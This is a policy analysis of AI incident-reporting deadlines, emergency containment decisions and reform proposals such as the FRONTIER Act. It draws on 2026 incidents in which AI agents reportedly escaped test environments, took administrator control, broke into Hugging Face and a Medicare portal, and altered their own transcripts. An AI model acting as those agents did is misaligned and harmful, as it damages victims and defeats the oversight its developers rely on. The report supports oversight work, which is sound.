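The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed in September, does not appear to require them to report incidents. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Two months after the signing, they concluded that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

An auditor might find an incident that a company had kept quiet about. That would help a victim only if the auditor or the company then told someone outside, and the accord is not known to require this.

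### What Singapore and Australia have asked for

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, asked the major AI companies for "full transparency immediately" after an incident. He said many other countries wanted the same. He argued that governments need to know in real time what has happened, and that the companies have that information. He described the talks as a work in progress but said the companies had generally cooperated.

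Singapore's government had said a week earlier that its agencies had received no reports of attacks by unsupervised AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*. The absence of reports is weak evidence that no attacks took place, since Australia received no report about the Medicare portal for twelve weeks. Tan Kiat How, a minister, told Singapore's parliament that organisations could not just wait for others to tell them they were being hacked.

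Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with Singapore's digital ministry on 14 October. The memorandum provides for technical exchanges on evaluating models, testing standards and incident response, but does not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models. No deadline for notifying the government is publicly known. The exchanges could still help officials interpret any report they receive.

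In Australia, OpenAI has promised a task force that will include independent Australian experts and recommend better ways to notify and coordinate with the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. The government has its own task force investigating the breaches and is considering further regulation. As of early December, neither Australia nor Singapore appears to have announced a binding deadline or a finished protocol.

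### When should the developer tell the victim?

Two OpenAI executives have described its new practice differently. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Australian hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He promised immediate notice and regular updates. Nine days later Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, said that OpenAI contacts an organisation immediately once it is "confident" it has identified something. He gave no time limit and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

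The two statements are compatible only if OpenAI can be confident before it finishes investigating. In the Medicare case, it might have become confident first that its agent had entered the portal, then that the access was unauthorised, and finally that it knew everything the agent had taken. OpenAI has admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. If "confident" means that the investigation is complete, Lehane's promise would allow the same delay again.

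Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis before OpenAI comes to them, while others want to know as soon as the company does. He wants each government to set its own deadline within common international standards, and compared this to the established norms for reporting flaws in software. OpenAI already has an *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) for telling software makers about flaws it finds in their products.

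An early notice gives the victim time to act. The agent that entered the Medicare portal retrieved credentials and wrote files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia could have replaced those credentials and saved its own logs without knowing why the agent was there. A vague early warning might lead a hospital to shut down a system over a few harmless queries, but the developer could reduce that risk by saying in the notice what it does not yet know. Waiting for a full analysis mainly helps the developer, which avoids having to correct itself.

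OpenAI supports making some notices compulsory. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) proposes that developers give prompt written notice if, during development or testing, a model both gets around another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information.

The Medicare breach would almost certainly meet both conditions. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare might not have been entitled to notice, because attempts to bypass its controls failed and the material the agents downloaded appears to have been public. In Victoria, the agents used an exposed access key, and it is unclear how much of the information they retrieved was meant to be accessible. OpenAI notified all the affected agencies anyway, so its current practice is broader than the duty it proposes. The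 law would also need to define "prompt" as a number of days to prevent another delay like the one in Australia.

### How governments could tell one another

If a developer doesn't report an incident, a government might still learn of it from another government. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, provided they already have an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It is unclear whether the EU has an arrangement with the United States, Singapore or Australia that would cover incident reports.

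The article permits EU officials to share information but does not require it. They can share only what they have, and they have no report from OpenAI on RubyGems. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, which may give it more to share.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a wider exchange on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, interested countries would start with a small pilot, agreeing on common incident categories and what information to share. Wong pointed out that governments and businesses that use AI models also see failures and near misses. Including their experience would make the exchange less dependent on what developers choose to disclose.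 No start date is publicly known.

The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September. Neither government appears to have published which incidents it covers, which officials would use it or how quickly they would have to pass on a warning. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital and the company told no one, the US government would have no warning to pass on. The Chinese government could have the same problem with its own developers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has also disclosed misalignment only months after it occurred, according to The Indian Express.

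## Would these deadlines be fast enough for an emergency decision?

These deadlines would be too slow for the most urgent decisions. A developer may have to stop an AI agent within minutes, and a hospital may have to take its network offline within an hour. The deadlines in the American and European laws range from 24 hours to 15 days, and none of them starts until somebody has recognised the incident. A report could still arrive in time for slower and costlier decisions, such as whether to shut down data centres.

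### What somebody would have to decide

The times below are estimates of how long each decision can reasonably take once there is credible evidence that an agent is out of control, assuming the people involved have prepared for it.

| Decision | Who would take it | Reasonable time | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an account or stop a run | The developer's on-call staff | Minutes | Some lost work |
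| Isolate a network | The victim's managers | Up to an hour | Staff work on paper and some treatment is delayed |
| Halt a model's service | The developer, possibly on a government's orders | A few hours | Every customer loses the model |
| Shut down data centres | Operators and senior officials | Hours for one site, days for many | Unrelated services fail too |

A stopped run can easily be restarted with little loss, so on-call staff should be able to stop one without a manager's approval. In practice, developers have not always acted quickly. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert on 27 June, and the company took five days to stop all use of the main model after identifying its agents as the Hugging Face attackers.

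A hospital has more to lose by isolating its network, because doctors may lose access to test results and prescriptions. It can decide within an hour only if it has already worked out which machines it can disconnect safely.

Precise times are available for one case of a developer halting a model's service. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, three days after their launch. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and by 9:59 p.m. requests to both models were failing, according to aicentral's newsletter *Grounded*. The shutdown took at most 4 hours and 38 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone but kept its older models running.

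Those hours cover only the time Anthropic took to carry out the order. It is unclear how long officials had known about the problem, a jailbreak that let people use the models to look for flaws in software. Anthropic objected that the problem was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). It also called the order disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The episode shows that a government can get a model switched off in an evening, but officials who act that fast may have to rely on disputed evidence.

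Halting a public service also does not stop a model that runs only inside the company, as most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. It does not stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines either.

Shutting down data centres is in a different category. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts containment measures into three classes by their severity:

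- **Class 0** covers local measures, up to disrupting a single data centre.
- **Class 1** covers shutting down groups of computers or whole cloud regions, and cutting parts of the network.
- **Class 2** covers widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure, including electricity, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

Gruetzemacher wrote the framework for catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so the incidents of 2026 would rank very low on it. An attack on one hospital would call for Class 0 measures. For Class 2, he wants very strong confirmation of the threat and approval at the highest political level, and he concedes that this confirmation may take time.

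He also distinguishes two ways of deciding. A "circuit breaker" is an automatic cut-off that people set up in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. He recommends it for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. He recommends a different approach for an AI system that resists control, in which officials authorise steps one at a time and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If they reconnect the machines too early, the system may start again.

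A circuit breaker doesn't depend on a report to an authority because it acts before anyone has written one. Officials need information before they can take deliberate steps, so a reporting deadline matters most for these more disruptive decisions.

### What exercises reveal about the delay

No published exercise appears to have timed these decisions, but several have shown what delays them. *Infinite Potential* (2025), by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes four exercises that RAND, a US research organisation, ran that year. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water, power and vehicles across the country, and nobody knew who was behind it.

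The players could not settle on a response without knowing who the attacker was. If it was China, they thought the United States should prepare for a wider conflict. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They considered those responses incompatible. The scenario then moved forward a week, by which time AI agents were confirmed to be responsible and had spread worldwide.

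That week was written into the script, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution takes. But it is plausible, since nine days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery of whose agents had done it. Waiting for attribution could easily delay an emergency response by a week.

The players found some measures worth taking regardless of who was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, which would require knowing which systems were in use and which were most at risk, and coordinating with the companies that built and ran them.

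In table-top exercises, European officials ran into a different delay because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which criminals exploited a fictional AI model that the government had funded. The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. When an open-weight model with similar abilities appeared in the second half, the officials lost the influence they had through the developer.

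In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Untested response plans also cause delay. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, from the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, summarises a discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025. It reports that many organisations have response plans their staff may never have practised, and that uncertainty about who is in charge wastes critical time. In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents, in which more than 50 experts practised sharing information for four hours.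 This is a start, but aviation and nuclear power require such drills routinely.

### How fast an intrusion spreads

The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move to a second machine after first getting into a network. Its 2026 *Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and counts only those it sees, so the figures may not represent all intrusions. Even if the true average were several times longer, most intruders would have reached a second machine well before a 24-hour deadline.

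Some programs have spread between organisations much faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of computers infected by Slammer, a self-copying program, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Infections by an earlier program, Code Red, doubled about every 37 minutes. Both were simple programs that exploited a single flaw, whereas an AI agent has to work out how to enter each new network. The agent may be much slower, but it can change its method when a flaw is fixed.

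No comparable average exists for attacks by AI agents. The agents at Hugging Face took about 13 hours to gain control of several clusters, which is a much bigger step than the first move to a second machine that breakout time measures.

### An attack on a hospital, hour by hour

Suppose an AI agent uses a stolen password to enter a hospital's network at hour 0. By hour 1 it has reached a second machine. At hour 6 a technician notices strange commands and blocks the account, but the agent has already collected other passwords and carries on.

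From hour 6 to hour 12, the hospital's security team looks for the cause. At hour 12 it has good grounds to believe that an intruder has disabled the booking system and copied patient records, which would make the incident reportable. If the agent is about as fast as the agents at Hugging Face, it could have administrator-level access by hour 13.

The hospital's most important decision, whether to isolate its network, therefore falls between hour 6 and hour 13. Most of that window is over before any reporting deadline starts to run. A call for help at hour 6 would be useful, but no American law would require one.

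The agent's developer learns at hour 48 that its model was involved, after the hospital traces the attack. By then the disruption has injured one patient and put others in immediate danger. The table shows the legal deadline for each report on one timeline. No hospital would be subject to all these laws, so the table applies each law separately to the same attack.

| Latest report | Rule | Who must know what for the clock to start |
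|---|---|---|
| Hour 36 | NIS2, early warning within 24 hours | A European hospital becomes aware of a significant incident at hour 12 |
| Hour 72 | SB 53, 24-hour notice | The developer discovers at hour 48 that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Hour 84 | CIRCIA, 72 hours, once in force | An American hospital reasonably believes at hour 12 that a covered incident has occurred |
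| Hour 96 | EU Code of Practice, 2 days | The developer becomes aware at hour 48 that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Hour 168 | EU Code of Practice, 5 days | The developer becomes aware at hour 48 that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Hour 408 | SB 53, 15 days | The developer discovers at hour 48 that a critical safety incident has occurred |

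If the hospital can restore its systems from backups, the disruption may not be irreversible, and Europe's five-day limit for a breach would more likely apply. The California rows are based on the assumption that officials would call this a loss of control.

At hour 84, the American hospital has three and a half days of information that could have helped others. CISA then has 24 hours to pass the report on, so other agencies might not see it until hour 108. Another hospital with the same weakness might hear nothing before then.

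Hour 48 is also an optimistic assumption for when the developer learns of its model's role. OpenAI took nine days to learn this after the break-in at Hugging Face. With the same delay, California's 24-hour notice would be due at hour 240 and the fuller report at hour 576, 24 days after the attack began.

### What waiting could cost

The cost of waiting depends on how fast the attack grows. If the number of affected systems doubles every day, then after *t* hours it has grown by a factor of

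growth = 2^(t/24)

After 72 hours that is 2³, or 8 times as many systems. After 15 days it is 2¹⁵, or 32,768 times as many.

This calculation assumes that growth is steady, that nobody slows the attack before it is reported, and that the attack stops as soon as it is reported. It also assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, so an attack that started in one and doubled daily would run out of hospitals in under 13 days. Real growth would slow well before that, because the remaining hospitals would be better defended or already on alert.

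The incidents of 2026 also do not suggest that the number of affected systems doubles daily. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations, but about many separate events over several months, and none of its agents is known to have spread from victim to victim at a steady rate. If the number of affected systems doubled weekly instead, it would multiply by about 1.3 in 72 hours and 4.4 in 15 days. At that pace, the 72-hour deadline looks reasonable, but the 15-day deadline would still allow substantial spread.

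Legislators did not base the deadlines on any estimate of how fast an attack spreads, and they could not have known which rate to choose. An official who receives a report does not know the rate either, at least on the first day. A short notice is most useful when the attack turns out to be spreading quickly, and those cases are hard to identify early.

### Reporting rules built for emergencies

Other reporting rules allow much less time. The last column applies the same assumption of daily doubling to each period, to make the periods comparable. It is not an estimate of how a reactor accident or an epidemic would grow.

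| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, to state and local authorities | 15 minutes | The plant declares an emergency | 1.01 times |
| US nuclear plants, to the federal regulator | 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency | 1.03 times |
| China, operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The operator discovers a sufficiently serious cyber incident | 1.03 times |
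| India, most organisations | 6 hours | The organisation notices a cyber incident or hears of it | 1.2 times |
| International Health Regulations | 24 hours | The country has assessed the event | 2 times |
| CIRCIA, once in force | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | 8 times |
| SB 53, ordinary report | 15 days | Discovery | 32,768 times |

American nuclear plants can meet their deadlines because they make most of the decision in advance. Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, such as a certain radiation reading or a loss of power that lasts a set time. Once the instruments show that the plant has passed one of these levels, its staff have 15 minutes to declare one of four classes of emergency, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. They must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately after that, and no later than an hour after the declaration. Someone authorized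 to declare an emergency is always on duty, and plants regularly rehearse with the authorities who would receive the call.

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, give a government 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) once it has assessed an event that might be an international emergency. The assessment can take up to 48 hours, so the whole process can take three days, the same as under CIRCIA. Officials work through four questions, including whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread across borders, and must notify WHO if the answer to any two is yes. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice. Every country has to keep a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO cannot fine a government that fails to notify it, so the system relies heavily on cooperation.

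India's six-hour rule dates from 2022. The national cyber agency, CERT-In, lists the kinds of incident that organisations must report, so they do not need a long debate about how serious an event is. The list includes unauthorised access to computer systems and attacks on systems related to AI. An organisation can report what it knows within six hours and add the rest later. Because the rule is so broad, CERT-In may receive many reports of little importance.

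Under China's rules, which took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident to their sector's authority and the police, and most other network operators have four hours. The rules grade incidents by measures such as how many people they affect, and only those above the lowest grade require a report. If an incident is in the top two grades, the sector's authority has half an hour to pass the report on to the national cyber regulator and the police ministry. The operator can report the basic facts before it knows the cause.

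China has also started to plan for emergencies caused by AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The listing gives officials a reason to decide how they would respond before an incident happens, though it does not itself specify a response.

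These systems reduce how much anyone has to work out before reporting and make sure that somebody is there to answer, but they don't make people investigate faster. An hour would be plenty of time to report that an agent had gained unauthorized administrator rights on a system, but far too little to decide whether its deception had "materially increased catastrophic risk", as SB 53 can require.

AI developers have no agreed equivalent of a nuclear plant's action levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, starting at level 0, which means nobody has observed signs of lost control in research, testing or production. After the attack on Hugging Face, the world is clearly above level 0. But the levels are meant to help policymakers and researchers follow the overall risk, while an on-call engineer needs to know which alert means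 that a run must stop.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) comes closer. It would require notice within 24 hours of discovering an incident, which it defines as any event that weakens a claim in the safety argument a developer has already made to the government. If OpenAI had claimed that its test environment kept agents off the internet, then the first time an agent got online would have been an incident, even if no one was hurt. The approach works only if developers make specific claims, since no event can clearly contradict a vague one.

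### Must every report be fast?

Legal deadlines are maximums, and many organisations call for help long before the deadline or, like Hugging Face in July, without any known duty to report. A hospital whose booking system has failed, for example, is unlikely to wait the full 72 hours the law allows before asking for help. CISA takes calls at any hour.

Arnold and Llerena argue that only a small subset of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response from law enforcement and others. Many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, may allow slower reports, which would let companies concentrate on limiting the damage. Where a detailed report would get in the way, they too suggest a simple notice first, and it makes sense for the details to follow later.

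Limiting the fast deadline to urgent incidents is harder to justify for the notice itself, because somebody has to judge in the first hours which incidents are urgent. An official who heard about the attack on Hugging Face on 13 July would have had no good grounds for deciding it could wait, although it seems less urgent now that everybody knows how it ended. At that point, Hugging Face had removed the agents but did not know whose they were, whether they were still active elsewhere or what they wanted. Six days later, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure.

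Voluntary calls also come mostly from victims who have noticed serious damage. Services Australia could not call anyone about the Medicare portal until it knew an agent had been there. Calls are less likely when an agent is quietly collecting passwords or computing power, although that may be the easiest time to stop it. The developer may be the only one who can see this behaviour, but it has more reason than a victim to wait until it is sure.

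Supporters of reporting laws expect them to help in emergencies. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, lists coordinating the response to major incidents "where speed is critical" among their purposes. A report can serve this purpose only if the office that receives it has people on duty, a plan and the authority to act. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to stop an agent. The Future Society writes that "reporting is not response" and finds no federal plan in the United States for what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

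A faster deadline would achieve little if nobody read the report until Monday. For some severe incidents, the experts convened by The Future Society questioned whether detection followed by response can work at all, however fast the reporting. In those cases, the decision to stop the agent has to be made before the incident, either as an automatic cut-off or as a standing instruction to the staff on duty.

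## What changes to reporting and investigation have been proposed?

Since July 2026, lawmakers and researchers have proposed that AI developers report a loss of control within two or three days, even when it hurts nobody. Such a rule could have alerted a government to OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face. In the Medicare case, the report would have come about three weeks earlier, but it could not have come in June, because OpenAI did not find the breach until mid-August.

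The research organisation GovAI covers most of the ideas now under discussion in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September. Kara points out that several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, yet the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. He makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

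1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of telling whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

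### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Under SB 53, developers mostly have to report an incident only if it causes an injury or enormous damage. On 18 September Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He asked the agency to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The wider definition would cover the Hugging Face attack.

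The agency met the deadline, with advice from Cal OES and four outside experts. It recommended requiring reports within 48 hours, or within 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent, according to the Arabic-language news site Khaberni. Newsom's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), called for expanded incident reporting but gave no new definition.

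None of this binds developers until the Legislature acts. On 1 December, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could start preparing, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). An executive order cannot change the definition in SB 53. The new Legislature will meet for about two hours on 7 December and then recess until 4 January, when Xavier Becerra becomes governor, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting", but a California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028 unless legislators pass it as an urgent measure.

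Arnold and Llerena, of the legal research institute LawAI, propose principles, rather than finished text, for amending SB 53 and similar laws. They would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Examples are unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology, and failures of a company's safeguards. A stolen model or a loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. They also want to let an agency adjust the list of reportable events by regulation, since an event that is surprising now may be well understood in a few years.

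In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Like SB 53, it would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which don't require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department, down from 15 days in a discussion draft about seven weeks earlier.

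The bill does not appear to have come to a vote. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised that one of the committee's first hearings will be on AI risks, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

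The table applies the two proposed deadlines to events OpenAI noticed in 2026. It assumes that each event would have counted as an incident, that the deadlines ran from the day OpenAI noticed it, and that mid-August means August 15.

| What OpenAI noticed | Date | Due under California's 48 hours | Due under the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | 26 May | 28 May | 29 May |
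| Agents misusing an internal service | 27 June | 29 June | 30 June |
| Agents with administrator-level control of that service | 5 July | 7 July | 8 July |
| Its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | 22 July | 23 July |
| The breach of the Medicare portal | 15 August | 17 August | 18 August |

Officials would have received a report on any of the first three events before the break-in on 11 July. Instead, the first authorities known to have heard of the attack learned of it from Hugging Face afterwards. US officials would have heard about the Medicare breach a little over three weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia, though someone would still have had to tell Australia.

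All of this depends on OpenAI judging that it had lost control. Its on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, and they might equally have decided that they had not lost control. The FRONTIER Act leaves "loss of control" open to interpretation, and Arnold and Llerena warn that the concept is hard to pin down. Lawmakers could avoid much of the argument by listing events that an engineer can see in a log. A list that included an agent reaching a network it was barred from, using a credential nobody gave it, or making itself an administrator would clearly have covered the event of 5 July.

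Even then, officials might not have stopped the tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model only after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which nobody could have justified on 8 July. But an official could have called OpenAI and asked why it had resumed its cyber evaluations the day before.

Officials could probably handle the number of reports about losses of control, though critics worry that wide reporting duties would overwhelm them with trivial reports. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. If five developers each reported 80 in a year, an office would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. By comparison, CISA expects about 26,000 reports a year under CIRCIA.

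Counting every blocked attempt to leave a test environment as a near miss would greatly increase the number of near misses. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports and would let companies anonymise and combine them, which would suit blocked attempts. An agent that gets past a control should still require a prompt notice, because in July a quarterly summary would have arrived too late. Officials should be careful about reading a fall in reports as good news, since a developer may have trained its agents to stop escaping, or only to escape less visibly.

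Other industries divide incident reporting between compulsory and voluntary systems. Wei and Heim compared nine of these industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They chose industries with well-established reporting and classified selected systems by seven design choices drawn from the literature, such as who receives the reports and whether reporters stay anonymous. These industries generally require reports of severe harm and leave lesser events to voluntary reporting. Because Wei and Heim picked the systems to illustrate different designs, their comparison cannot show which design prevents the most accidents.

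Kara's proposal to make near-miss reporting compulsory goes further than most industries do. There is good reason to go further with AI, because Wei and Heim themselves doubt that competing developers would report much voluntarily.

### One national rule or several

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on incident reporting, transparency and outside audits, including SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Developers would then have one deadline and one definition to follow, instead of having to compare three statutes during an emergency. The federal definition would also improve on SB 53, as Cal OES reads it, for attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

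The bill would bar states from setting a stricter rule, so a 72-hour deadline would replace California's 48-hour one. It also has no clause to restore state law if a court strikes down the federal duties. Companies might challenge those duties as compelled speech, and if they won, developers could end up with no reporting duty. Congress could remove that risk by adding a sentence that overrides state law only while the federal duties are in force. It could also set a federal minimum and let states require more, but developers would then not get the single rule they want.

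A national system also needs staff. The FRONTIER Act would put reporting under a new official at the Commerce Department but provides no money for the office, whereas California already has a working reporting portal.

### A short notice, then a full report

A faster deadline is easier to defend if the first report can be short. Arnold and Llerena propose that a thorough report not be due until the event is over or officials ask for it.

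On 7 July, OpenAI could have written in a few minutes that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, that staff had taken the service offline and repaired it, and that testing was resuming. Explaining how the agents had been communicating would have taken much longer, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have sent the name of the website and the date of the access in August, and worked out afterwards what the agent had taken.

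The first notice does not need to describe the flaw, which could help other attackers if the notice leaked before the flaw was fixed. The greater danger is that the developer never files a full report. The FRONTIER Act requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves the rest to future regulations. The EU's Code of Practice requires a final report, but only after the developer considers the incident resolved. A law could instead set a deadline for the full report, such as 60 days after the first notice, and let the developer list the questions it still cannot answer.

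### Incidents that nobody has noticed

For the Medicare breach to come to light sooner, somebody would have had to read OpenAI's logs earlier or recognise the agent from outside.

Kara's recommendation on attribution could help with this. For example, an agent might identify its developer to every website it visits. If the agent at the Medicare portal had done so, Services Australia could have contacted OpenAI in June, provided somebody was looking at the portal's logs. The method works less well against agents that hide their origin. At Hugging Face, the agents relayed commands through other people's services, which would probably have removed any identification.

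A searchable record kept by the developer would be harder to evade. If developers had been required to record which outside systems their agents contacted, Hugging Face could have asked the main developers in the week of the attack whether its servers appeared in their records. OpenAI might then have linked its agents to the attack several days before 20 July. Relays would still have hidden some of the agents' traffic. The agents also tampered with some of their own transcripts, so the record would have to be kept where they could not reach it.

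Such searches are possible only if the data still exists, so Kara wants the law to specify what developers must preserve. A large company could afford the storage. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of old logs, and storing that much at an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $1 million a month, or roughly what OpenAI spends on two days of searching. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because the logs of a public product contain things that customers typed in confidence. Lawmakers could limit long retention to test and training runs, where most of the known incidents of 2026 began, and to sessions that a developer's monitors have flagged.

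More people could also be allowed to report incidents. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has argued for combining compulsory and voluntary reporting with reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Wei and Heim illustrate what additional reporters contribute with collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, an estimated 91% of which are reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports come through one central system, but air traffic staff supply another 7% and add details to a further 7% that others had already reported.

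The FRONTIER Act would let the public submit reports but would not protect employees who do so. California law already protects some AI whistleblowers, and the November recommendations would extend this protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. In June, an engineer who disagreed with letting the run continue might have told an official if the law had protected the engineer and made the event reportable.

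In his order, Newsom also asked whether large developers should have to accept independent auditors on their premises. An auditor on site at OpenAI could have seen the alarms as they came in. The recommendations would require auditors to give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Developers will object that outsiders would learn their trade secrets, and the usual answer is confidentiality rules with real penalties.

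Auditors' independence is harder to secure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they depend on for work. The expert panel therefore suggested that the state might assign auditors instead of letting developers hire them, and that the state should be able to revoke auditors' licences.

### A board that looks for causes

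The FRONTIER Act would give the office that receives incident reports no power to demand documents or testimony. Arnold and Llerena want investigative powers because officials often cannot know which details they need until a serious incident has happened. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), the consumer advocate J.B. Branch called for a congressional investigation, arguing that developers otherwise decide what outsiders learn.

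Such powers would have changed what the authorities could find out, though they would not have brought either case to them any sooner. An investigator with a subpoena could have asked who decided to continue the tests in June and July, a question outside the scope OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood.

Reformers most often cite the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Airlines must notify it immediately of an accident and preserve the wreckage and recordings. The board can subpoena records and witnesses. It publishes what it considers the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) do that. The FAA may reject a recommendation but must respond to it.

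Several rules keep the search for causes separate from blame. Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although the facts its investigators collect can be presented in court in other ways. The airline and the manufacturer may help investigate because they know the aircraft best, but they may not send their lawyers or insurers. If the attorney general finds signs that a crash was a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead.

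That last rule would be useful for AI incidents, because nobody knows at first whether a person told the agent to attack. A board could start collecting transcripts on the first day and hand the case to the FBI if the prompts showed that a person had ordered the attack. Otherwise, the board would continue investigating, since these are the cases the FBI has least reason to pursue.

The closest proposal in Congress to a board for investigating AI incidents is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate only major cyber incidents. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been serious enough to qualify, but the Medicare breach might not have been, since OpenAI says its agent saw no individual records. It is unclear whether the board could compel a developer to hand over transcripts. Without that power, it would depend on developers inviting it to investigate, as METR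 and Redwood did.

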